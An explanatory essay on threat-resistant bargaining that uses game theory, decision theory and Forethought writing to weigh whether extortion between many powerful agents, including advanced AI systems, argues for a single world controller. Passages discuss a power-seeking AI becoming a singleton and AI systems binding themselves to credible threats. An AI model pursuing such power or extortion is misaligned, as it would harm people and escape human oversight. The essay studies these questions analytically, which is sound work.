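# Threat-resistant bargaining and the case for a single world controller

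## Threats, extortion and futures with one or many controllers

Threat-resistant bargaining is the study of how agents with conflicting goals might deal with one another so that threats gain them little or cause little harm. It draws on game theory, the philosophy of coercion, the study of war and, more recently, work on advanced AI systems that may one day negotiate with each other. It matters partly because of a worry about the long-run future. If many powerful agents with different values share that future, some will try to extort others, some targets will refuse, and some threateners will then carry out their threats. A person who expects the damage to be large may conclude that a single agent should be in control. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "in control" means and what counts as a threat.

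### One controller or many

The usual word for a world with one controller is *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applies it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, among which he counts taxation and the allocation of territory. ("Threat" has its everyday sense there, and covers a rival army as much as a blackmailer's letter.)

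Bostrom leaves open who holds these powers and how they use them. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, which might enforce a few background conditions so lightly that the inhabitants barely noticed it. A singleton does not need a government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those cultures and their values together as the agency. He says the same of a moral code that requires its followers to favour other followers, once it has spread so far that holdouts gain by joining and everyone can check who complies.

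A singleton can also be full of disagreement. It might resemble a liberal state on a larger scale, with many people pursuing their own ends and some blackmailing each other. It is a singleton only if no one inside or outside can challenge the top level. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

In a multipolar future, by contrast, several independent agents hold lasting power and none can overrule the rest. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "multipolar" more narrowly, for a future that several artificial superintelligences shape by cooperating or fighting. A future in which several superintelligences enforced one code on each other would be multipolar in their sense, but might still amount to a singleton in Bostrom's.

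Writers disagree about which kind of future is better, mostly for reasons unconnected with extortion. Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that uses up the resources at stake. His main case against is that everything depends on one power. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to do this. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards many controllers. Suppose each new AI system has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. Roughly a tenth of a large population of them will then side with humanity, whereas a lone victor has only a one in ten chance of doing so. They concede that the comparison could reverse if the many fall into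 persistent conflict, and extortion is one way such conflict could start.

### What makes a threat a threat

A threat, in the sense the argument needs, is a commitment to do something unless the target complies. The threatener would not otherwise do it, and she has chosen it because it harms him. Extortion is the use of a threat to get resources or concessions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) centred his analysis on the oddity that the threatener claims she will respond to a situation in a way she would plainly prefer not to once it arises.

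He suggests the word *warning* for when a speaker says she will do something that she would have reason to do anyway. For example, a landowner is warning a trespasser if she says she will call the police, but threatening him if she says she will shoot. A warning gives true information about the speaker's incentives, and both sides may be glad of it.

Trade offers are harder to separate from threats, because both have the logical form "I will do this if and only if you do that". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a robber and a drug company each propose "your money or your life". The difference is that the company leaves someone who refuses as ill as he would have been without it, whereas the robber kills him. So refusing to help, even callously, is not a threat if the refuser would have withheld the help anyway. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*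 (2025), an essay on whether bargaining between moral views could lead to a very good future, describes the contrast from the target's side. Someone who is threatened will probably think the world worse than if the threatener had never been involved, whether or not he gives in.

Plain aggression is unconditional. A thief who grabs the money leaves the victim nothing to decide. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates physical coercion, which works by force, from volitional coercion, which arranges the victim's situation so that he must act to avoid harm. Whether an act is lawful is a poor guide to whether proposing it is a threat. Kiener mentions someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but if the speaker had no wish to do it until she saw what she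 might gain by staying silent, she is making a threat.

All these distinctions depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which philosophers call the baseline. It is sometimes very hard to determine. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

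A moral baseline does not help much when the parties disagree deeply about values, since each will prefer the one that suits him. The normal course of events is not a stable baseline either. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet only makes them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman proposed instead comparing the offer with what would have happened without the proposer's interference. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer prevents a destitute islander from building a boat and leaving, then offers him a job for a pittance. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the islander would have been better off without the interference than he would be with the job.

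Under the definition of a threat given above, the baseline is what the threatener would do if only her hope of influencing the target were removed. Suppose Alice begins damaging Bob's property every year and then offers to stop for a fee. If she would have left the property alone had Bob been unable to pay, she is extorting him, however regular the damage has become. But if Nozick's slave owner really beats the slave for no reason, the definition has the uncomfortable result that his offer to stop is not extortion, although he is still an aggressor. This definition needs no shared morality because it depends on facts about the threatener. However, those facts concern her motives, which Bob may have no way to check, and Alice has an incentive to pretend that she wants the damage for its own sake, or even to make herself want it.

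### Alice, Bob and the power to commit

A numerical example shows what makes a threat effective. Alice demands 10 from Bob and says she will harm him if he refuses. The numbers measure how good or bad each outcome is for each of them. Alice loses nothing by backing down.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob pays | 10 | −10 |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
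| Bob refuses, Alice carries out the threat | −1 | −50 |

If Alice cannot bind herself to carry out her threat, she will walk away when Bob refuses, because harming him would lower her payoff by 1 and walking away would leave it unchanged. Bob can predict this, so her threat gives him no reason to give in.

Alice planning to punish a refusal and Bob paying is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing plans alone. Alice's plan doesn't hurt her because she never has to carry out the punishment as long as Bob pays. Game theorists introduced a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, partly to exclude such cases, as the Effective Altruism Foundation notes in its research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI. This stricter concept requires each plan to also make sense at every point that play could reach, including just after Bob refuses.

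Now suppose Alice can make a credible commitment, one that binds her later conduct and that Bob can see and believe. She might lodge a bond of 2 with a third party, which she forfeits if Bob refuses and she fails to punish him. After a refusal, she loses 1 by punishing and 2 by relenting, so she will punish. Bob then loses 10 if he pays and 50 if he refuses, so he pays. By the same reasoning, any demand below 50 would have worked.

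Bonds are only one way to make a commitment credible. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) sorts the methods into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Schelling's driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop is reducing his freedom of action, while an insurance company that goes to court over a small claim to protect its reputation in later cases is changing its future payoffs. AI systems might have better tools than either. One example, from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, is an AI that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. The agenda comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs.

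Schelling and Slantchev both reject the idea that Alice's threat works because she has so much less to lose than Bob. If she would lose 60 by punishing him, a bond of 61 would make the threat work just as well, since she expects never to have to carry it out. Schelling does accept that how much she has to lose matters somewhat once people can make mistakes, because she then has to consider that she might have to punish Bob.

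Alice's commitment has moved the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, from 0 for both to −1 for Alice and −50 for Bob. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Bob's payment is a Pareto improvement over the new disagreement point, since Alice goes from −1 to 10 and Bob from −50 to −10, but not over the old one, since Bob loses 10. Anyone who recommends whatever beats the disagreement point for both sides, without asking how that point was set, will therefore recommend that Bob pay.

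When both of them know everything relevant, the last row of the table never happens. Bob pays if Alice can bind herself and he sees it, and ignores her if she can't. As Schelling wrote, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." If Bob has already visibly bound himself to refuse, a threat would only lose Alice 1, so she makes none. She would also make none if Bob refused only some of the time, as long as he did so often enough.

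### Why agents carry out threats anyway

Students of war face the same puzzle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting causes losses. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to reach it without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from doing so, not just that each side had something to gain from fighting. Alice's threat fits this pattern closely, because carrying it out destroys 51 between the two of them and wins her nothing.

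The simplest answer is that Bob misjudges Alice's resolve. He may suspect that the bond is fake. If he thinks the chance that she will follow through is less than one in five, he expects to lose less than 10 by refusing, so he refuses. If she does follow through, they both suffer. Fearon thinks this answer is incomplete, because Alice could just show Bob the contract. For the mistake to persist after they talk, one side must have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Alice's resolve meets both conditions whenever her proof is imperfect, since a bluffing Alice would say the same things as a committed one.

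Bob can have secrets too. Suppose that one Bob in ten is tough and would lose only 5 from the punishment, so he will not pay 10 to avoid it. He could tell Alice this, but every vulnerable Bob would tell her the same. She can demand 4, which both kinds will pay, or demand 10, which the tough ones will refuse. Demanding 10 brings her 8.9 on average (nine chances in ten of gaining 10, one in ten of losing 1), so she does that and has to carry out her threat one time in ten. The smaller demand would be better for her only if more than about 55% of Bobs were tough. Powell (2006) describes this risk-return trade-off for states that make offers, where a larger offer is more likely to avert war. Alice and Bob are both acting rationally, even when she carries out the threat and he loses 5 while she loses 1.

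Fearon's second mechanism is the inability to make binding promises. A demand for payment implies a promise to leave Bob alone afterwards, which Bob may have no reason to believe. If he expects five more demands of the same size, giving in costs him 60 altogether, and he would rather lose 50 now, assuming that this ends the demands. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would willingly swear silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. Fearon adds a third possibility, that the thing in dispute cannot be divided, but he finds it less convincing because the parties can usually make side payments.

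Incompatible commitments are the remaining cause, and the one that better means of commitment could make worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If people there bargain face to face, whoever speaks first wins. If they bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer at the moment of signing, two letters can cross in the post and leave both writers stuck with demands that cannot both be met. Similarly, Alice may commit to punishing refusal on the same morning that Bob commits to refusing. By the afternoon both would like to call off the punishment, since the threat has already failed and only Alice's commitment gives her a reason to carry it out. But she cannot easily get out of that commitment, which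 was the only reason it was worth making.

Schelling thought that fear of such a clash would discourage people from committing, but it does not discourage everyone equally. If an agent is known to be unable to receive messages, news that the other side has already committed cannot deter it, so the other side has to hold back.

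## The argument from extortion to a single controller

Even when a threatener and her target are both rational, the threat can still be carried out, though neither wanted that. Concluding that one agent should be in control takes several more steps. The full argument is a reconstruction from the work of several writers, none of whom asserts every premise.

1. Many agents with different values will be able to make credible commitments.
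2. Some of them will threaten what others value.
3. Some of them will carry out their threats.
4. Executed threats destroy value out of proportion to the resources they use.
5. A single controller would end such threats within its domain.
6. Nothing short of a single controller would do so.
7. A single controller would not cost more than it saves.

If all seven premises are true, a future with one controller is better than a multipolar one. Proposals for threat-resistant bargaining mainly challenge premises 3, 4 and 6. They are meant to make executed threats rarer or less harmful, and if independent agents can do that themselves, they don't need a controller for it. The proposals barely address premise 7, which is about whether a controller would be any good.

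### Threats and trade

The first four premises draw mainly on *Convergence and Compromise*, which Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wrote for Forethought in August 2025. Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly hopeful about bargaining in general. If most people want a comfortable and recognisably human future, while a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such deals are the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one. The deals require binding promises, and the two expect superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad.

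The main ground for premise 1 is that an extortionist could use the same technology. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill imagines groups that modify or bind themselves to produce things that others regard as bad unless those others pay. It is therefore awkward to be optimistic about trade in the far future while denying that agents will be able to make credible threats. An agent that can rewrite its own goals, and show others that it has done so, needs no enforcer to make its threat credible. This is a reply to the objection that a contract needs two willing parties, and often an enforcer who might decline to enforce a threat.

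The other half of premise 1, that there will be many agents with different values, is easier to doubt. Their values might converge, though Moorhouse and MacAskill think they won't converge closely enough. People agree on the importance of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. Small differences in those goals could then matter a great deal, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but not after 100 miles. There also might not be many agents for long. *The Polarity Problem*, the draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, suggests that a power-seeking AI will probably become a singleton, whether or not anyone argues for one, if it gains power quickly compared with the time before the next such system appears.

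Premise 2 is about extortion, not hard bargaining. *Extortion and trade negotiations* points out that a haggler who says she will walk away is also making a sort of threat. But if she does walk away, the other side is no worse off than if she had never come.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Bob can't agree that Alice's commitment to her threat did no harm, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade can agree that about the contract that made it possible.

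Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. According to a footnote in Forethought's essay, these threats are less worrying because Alice generally gets more leverage from the same sacrifice by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to remove a compensating amount of good. Threats of destruction can still be powerful. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can spend $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000. If Bob cares only about money, he should pay as soon as he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that she would press it. But Alice can never destroy more than Bob has, whereas the number of animals she could breed and mistreat has no comparable limit. On the other hand, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the law today offers much less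 recourse against someone who threatens to withhold a large benefit, so such threats may be harder to outlaw even though they give less leverage.

If targets visibly refuse often enough, Alice has no reason to start making such threats, and this is the best reason to doubt premise 2. If targets do give in, Moorhouse and MacAskill point to a different danger. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to threaten anyone. They would then hand over resources to extortionists without ever extorting any themselves, and could lose most of what they have even if nobody ever carried out a threat. This gives advocates of a single controller a second argument, which doesn't need premises 3 and 4. It also means that a scheme that keeps threats from being carried out by having every target give in would leave much of the problem in place.

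### Whether anyone would carry them out

Private information and incompatible commitments can lead even rational agents to carry out threats, and more intelligence may not help much. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have failed to reach a deal in the Cuban missile crisis. Each side needs initial assumptions about the other, called priors, and many different sets of priors are reasonable. An AI system might get its priors from the random starting values of its neural network, or from the other agents it happened to meet in training. One system could then be confident that its threat is credible while the other is confident that the threat is a bluff.

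Ideas of fairness could clash in the same way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Torges cites experiments in which Western university students offered 42–48% on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. He takes this to suggest that people learn different bargaining rules from their upbringing, as AI systems might from their training. If two systems with different rules tried to agree on a common one first, they would have to bargain over which to choose, because any common rule would favour one of them. That bargaining could fail for the same reason.

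Carrying out a threat can even be profitable if other people are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets, one of whom resists. Punishing him shows the other nineteen that she is serious. Suppose each punishment costs her 1 and she wants 10 from each target. If she punishes one and the rest then pay in full, she makes 189. If nobody openly resists but each target haggles her down to 8, she makes 160. She therefore does better with one open resister than with twenty hagglers, unless the hagglers pay more than 9.45 each on average.

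The best objection to premise 3 is that Alice and Bob both lose when she carries out a threat, so they share an interest in settling the matter another way. Torges accepts that advanced systems might reason their way to a bargaining rule they can all accept, though he sees no guarantee that training will favour such reasoning. The shared interest is weaker when other agents are watching, because Alice may gain more in reputation than she loses by carrying out the threat. Proposals that work for two isolated agents therefore need further justification when there are many agents.

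### How much an executed threat destroys

Premise 4 is about proportion. Take a future without threats, in which all resources go towards good things, and call its value 1. Now let threateners spend a share t of all resources on carrying out threats, and let each unit they spend do k times as much harm as it would otherwise have done good. The future loses the good that those resources would have produced, which is t, and also suffers the harm, which is kt. Its value is therefore

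V = 1 − t − kt

A footnote in the Forethought essay gives two examples in which executed threats use 1% of resources to produce the worst things possible. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future's value is 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the value is 1 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The value is zero when t = 1/(1 + k), where t is the share of resources used by executed threats and k is the weight of bads relative to goods.

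| Weight of bads, k | Value when t = 1% | Share of resources that brings the value to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | about 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | about 0.99% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | about 0.1% |

Someone can have a high k because they hold a negative-leaning view, on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. But someone who weighs the two equally would also arrive at k = 10 if producing a given amount of suffering took a tenth of the resources needed to produce the same amount of happiness.

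The formula is too optimistic in assuming that the rest of the future goes as well as possible. Setting aside s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of only 5–10% of the best achievable. If a threat-free future were worth 0.1, then spending 1% of resources on worst-case threats at k = 1 would leave 0.099 − 0.01 = 0.089, a loss of 11% rather than the 2% in the original calculation. When asked in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* whether the essay series assumes that the future will be good by default, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they do not regard them as very unlikely.

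It is too pessimistic in another respect, since t need not stay the same as k rises. If Bob weighs bads a hundred times as heavily as goods, Alice can extort 1% of all resources from him by threatening to spend just over 0.01% of them on what he hates. If she then carries out the threat, he loses roughly as much as she demanded, which is far less than the value of the whole future. She would have to threaten more if he doubted her resolve, and she might make larger or more frequent demands because each threat requires so few resources. Still, the value falls to −0.01 only if threateners actually spend 1% of all resources on the worst outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer that share as an illustration, not a forecast. They say they haven't looked into threats in much depth, and that little public writing exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

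Alice will threaten whatever her target hates, but third parties may not mind it. If she desecrates a shrine that nobody visits, the worshipper is horrified, but someone who cares only about pleasure and pain loses only the resources she used. So for any given view of value, kt should include only the executed threats that are bad according to that view.

The formula also assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, which is false on many views. On a view that is bounded above, there is a limit to how good a future can get, however much it contains. Whether executed threats matter then depends on whether the limit applies before or after the bads are subtracted. Suppose the limit is 100, and a future contains 10,000 units of good and 500 units of bad from executed threats. If the bads are subtracted first, 9,500 units remain, so the future still reaches the limit of 100 and the threats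 have made it no worse. If the limit applies to the goods alone, the future is worth 100 − 500 = −400. A limit of −100 on the bads would raise this to zero, but additional goods could not raise it any further.

Forethought's essay gives a verdict for each type of view, assuming that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. A future is "mostly great" if it achieves most of the value it could have had.

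| View of value | Prospects for a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, bads subtracted first, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely |
| Bounded above, bads subtracted first, bads much heavier | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted separately, lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper one | Unlikely; the future is worth zero at most |
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted separately, no lower limit or a far more distant one | Unlikely; the future is probably worse than nothing |
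| Unbounded above, bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
| Unbounded above, bads much heavier | Unlikely |

The uncertainty in the fifth row comes more from trade than from threats. Two groups with different moral views have little to offer each other if each wants as many resources as possible for its own purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which view is correct. Since most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, they conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats from being executed, even if that means giving up other things they value. An advocate of a single controller would say that those things include the multipolar future.

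### What a single controller would change

Premise 5 looks almost true by definition, since a singleton by Bostrom's account can put down any challenge to itself. Hoffman adds in *Paths to singleton* that an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any agent of similar power. But this covers threats against the controller, and premise 5 is plausible only if the controller also stops its subjects from extorting each other, which a singleton might not care to do, and refrains from extortion itself. Other civilisations might lie beyond its domain, and Torges mentions that some acausal bargaining could remain, in which agents have no contact but can reason about what each other would do.

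Torges comes closest to arguing for one system, although he is concerned with bargaining failures of every kind, not extortion in particular. He suggests that AI developers could prevent their systems from fighting either by building separate systems that bargain in compatible ways or by building one system together. He prefers the joint system for this problem because it leaves no AI systems to bargain with each other. He also thinks that developers would find the agreement harder to go back on and that it would end the race between them. But he notes that the developers would still have to reconcile their aims within the joint system and that the merger might speed up AI development. He leaves the question of whether such agreements are a good idea overall for future work.

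Threats come up explicitly in a more recent exchange. Moorhouse (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposed that countries such as the United States and China agree to share future power while neither knows which would otherwise prevail. He hopes this would make the future more pluralistic. A commenter called OscarD worried more than Moorhouse about war, threats and wasteful competition for resources in space, and suggested that the two countries build one superintelligence in which each has some influence. OscarD thinks it would be easier to trade between moral views inside one agent than between two agents. OscarD calls this short comment tentative and doesn't try to show that the alternatives fail.

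It does, however, contain an argument for premise 6. OscarD notes that the two powers might have to build a joint AI anyway to enforce any other deal between them. If every reliable ban on threats needs an enforcer whom nobody can defy, that enforcer is already a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that a legal system could reliably exclude such threats.

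"Nothing short of a single controller" is still a very strong claim. Premise 6 could be false even if the alternatives left some threats in place, provided that those threats did less damage than a controller would. In Torges's simple model, compatible systems prevent conflict just as well as a joint one. Developers might agree on how to train their systems for negotiation, or on a common measure of welfare for the systems to pursue and a way to punish any that deviate. Torges thinks that today's developers are better placed to do this than the AI systems that will succeed them, because the developers can't yet tell whom an arrangement would favour and so have less to quarrel about. He also suspects that developers would often find compatibility easier than a merger, and he knows of no case in which rivals built a single system purely to solve a coordination problem.

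A model of ordinary organisations provides some evidence that partial remedies can work. In *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, Barron and Guo model a principal who deals with a series of agents. The agents talk to each other, so they can all punish a principal who cheats one of them, which keeps the principal honest. But an agent can also shirk and then demand pay by threatening to tell the others that the principal cheated. Such threats can destroy cooperation completely. Investigating whether the agents did their work can deter the extortion and restore some of the cooperation. The model assumes that someone can investigate, which may be hard among superintelligent rivals.

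### The price of a single controller

How good a controller must be for premise 7 to hold depends on k. If executed threats take up 1% of resources and bads weigh as much as goods, the multipolar future keeps 98% of its value, and a controller would have to do better than that. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the multipolar future is worth −0.01, so a controller who achieved only a twentieth of the possible value would be an improvement. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that threats could make a future of trade and compromise worse than extinction.

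But the same k applies to the controller's own conduct. A controller that spent 1% of all resources on cruelty, or on some industry that happened to cause enormous suffering, would also bring the value down to −0.01, and no rival power could stop it. People with negative-leaning views therefore have the most to fear from both a multipolar future full of threats and a bad singleton. They cannot settle the choice by the weight of suffering alone, but also need some reason to think that the controller is less likely to cause it.

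Moorhouse and MacAskill do not endorse a singleton. In their Forethought essay, they count concentrated power among the obstacles to a great future, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view. They disagree with some readers of their drafts, who thought that even a global dictator, given good conditions, would probably discover what is valuable and pursue it. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien and not be motivated by them. If there are none, a dictator who reflects at length has no particular reason to reach the same views as anyone else. MacAskill's *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* puts preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives at the top of its list of priorities.

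A joint controller of the kind OscarD proposes would avoid part of this objection, because it would represent more than one set of values. But before creating it, its founders would have to agree on how much influence each gets, and they could still threaten one another during that negotiation.

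## Refusing to give in to threats

An extortionist gains nothing from a target who never gives in. If independent agents could all adopt a policy of never giving in and make it known, extortion would be unprofitable even without a controller to suppress it, and premise 6 would be false. But threateners may not know a target's policy, may not care about it, or may have committed to carrying out their threats before the target committed to refusing.

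### How often Bob has to refuse

In the earlier example, Alice demands 10 from Bob, and punishing him costs her 1. Suppose she has bound herself to follow through, and he refuses with probability q. She then expects

10(1 − q) − q = 10 − 11q

This is positive until q reaches 10/11, or about 91%. If Bob refuses more often than that, she does better to leave him alone. For a demand of d and a punishment that costs her c, refusal deters her when

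q > d / (d + c)

| Demand, d | Cost to Alice of punishing, c | Bob must refuse more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 40 | 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |

Refusing occasionally protects Bob if Alice's demand is small or if she would lose a lot by punishing him. If the demand is large and she would lose little, he has to refuse almost every time. He also has to know roughly how much she would lose, c. If he thinks c is 10 and refuses 60% of the time, but c is really 1, she still expects to gain 3.4 by threatening him.

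The condition applies only if Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat. If she can back down without penalty, she loses nothing by bluffing, so she may keep bluffing however often Bob refuses.

The harm to Bob does not appear in the condition, but it determines how much he loses by refusing if Alice threatens him anyway. His average loss per threat is then 10(1 − q) + 50q, or 10 + 40q. At q = 10/11 this is about 46, compared with 10 if he always paid.

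Refusal is therefore a good policy only if it deters enough threateners. Suppose ten people would threaten Bob if they knew he would pay. He would lose 10 by paying each of them, or 50 each time one carried out the threat. Paying all ten would lose him 100. If he always refuses and nine of them give up, he loses 50, but if only seven give up, he loses 150. He breaks even when eight give up, because the punishment is five times as bad as the payment. If it were a hundred times as bad, refusal would have to deter 99 in every hundred threateners for him to break even.

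Alice decides whether to threaten Bob based on how often she expects him to refuse, which may differ from how often he actually does. If Bob always refuses but she thinks he refuses 80% of the time, she expects to gain 1.2 from a threat, so she threatens him and they both lose.

### Why refuse once the threat has arrived?

Once Alice has made a threat she is committed to carrying out, Bob does better by giving in than by refusing. If she can foresee that he will decide on that basis alone, his earlier promises to refuse won't deter her.

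Reputation may give him a reason to refuse. Refusing today costs him 40 more than paying, so it is worthwhile if it saves him more than four later payments of 10. Reputation gives him no reason to refuse if he expects no later threats, or if the present threat is so large that later savings couldn't make up for the loss from refusing.

Bob could also bind himself in advance, as Alice did. If he posts a bond of 41 that he forfeits if he pays her, giving in will cost him 51, so he will refuse. He needs a much bigger bond than she does, since a bond above 1 is enough to make her punish him. But his bond works only if Alice sees it before she commits herself.

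Some decision theorists think that Bob can do without a bond. The two standard theories of rational choice are causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, which recommends the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes a third, on which an agent should ask which output of his decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere that procedure is used. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to a sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, someone who predicts Bob accurately has worked out what his decision procedure will produce, so he should treat her prediction as depending on his decision, even if she made it yesterday.

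They apply this to a case they call mechanical blackmail. Alice has information that would cost her and Bob $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless Bob sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. Bob now receives her blackmail letter.

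Under either standard theory he should pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. Alice knows this, so she can safely blackmail anyone who follows those theories. A follower of functional decision theory reasons that if his decision procedure leads him to pay, Alice will have predicted this and blackmailed him, but if it leads him to refuse, she will almost certainly have left him alone. So he refuses, and if Alice is a perfect predictor, she never sends him the letter.

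Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.09% of the time she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs Bob $900 on average and paying costs him $1,000, so he should refuse even with the letter in his hand, knowing that this time he will lose the full $1,000,000. If her error rate is above 0.1%, he should pay. (They give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) This is the same break-even rule as before, because $1,000 is 0.1% of $1,000,000 just as 10 is a fifth of 50.

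Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai invented, leads to a similar conclusion. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article, explains that the best agent is the one with the best policy, where a policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. The agent judges policies by the beliefs he held before observing anything. In Counterfactual Mugging, someone tosses a fair coin and asks Bob for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gives him $1,000, provided she predicts that he would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying just costs him $100, and under the two standard theories he would keep the money. An updateless Bob pays because paying was the better policy before the toss. He likewise refuses to give in to a blackmail letter and accepts the loss, because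 a policy of refusing makes such letters rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of their theory that also chooses whole policies, though they think this matters only when several agents interact, as always happens in extortion.

### Do such theories defeat extortion?

One objection is that refusing to pay once the letter has arrived is irrational. Defenders of causal decision theory have long replied to such cases that a predictor can reward irrational people without making them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem is unfair if it punishes people for the theory they follow. But they consider the blackmail case fair, because Alice cares only about whether Bob will pay, not about how he decides. Few philosophers have been persuaded. One critic refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it, and then published *On Functional Decision Theory* to argue that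 the account is wrong and explain why it has gained little support in academic philosophy.

Bob may not need to settle that dispute to deter threats. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of the standard theories would gladly give something up to bind themselves to refuse before Alice makes her prediction. If agents can easily make binding commitments, a causal decision theorist can get the same protection by committing early. The newer theories help an agent who had no chance to commit beforehand.

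It matters more whether Alice responds to Bob's policy. In the mechanical blackmail case, she threatens only people she thinks will pay. Suppose instead that she commits to threatening everyone, without looking at their policies. The discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay on bargaining by agents of this kind, compares such a threatener to a stone with "Threat" written on it. Refusing won't change what she does, so Bob will pay if he adapts to her, and she will have gained by ignoring his policy.

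In the discussion, Alice and Bob face the same problem, since each would like to adopt a fixed policy and have the other adapt to it. This answers a defender of refusal who would say that Bob shouldn't adapt.

| | Bob refuses whatever Alice's policy is | Bob adapts to Alice's policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens whatever Bob's policy is** | Alice −1, Bob −50 | Alice 10, Bob −10 |
| **Alice threatens only if Bob would pay** | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Depends on whose policy is settled first |

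The theories do not determine which of them has to adapt. In this example, Alice has more reason to be stubborn than Bob does. She should threaten regardless if there is more than about a 9% chance that Bob will adapt. Assuming Alice would always threaten Bob if she knew he would adapt, he should refuse regardless only if there is less than a 20% chance that she is equally stubborn.

Other considerations may favour the target. The same discussion mentions, for instance, that targets could cooperate with each other. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but thinks several common arguments for this view are weak, including the argument that conflict leaves everyone worse off.

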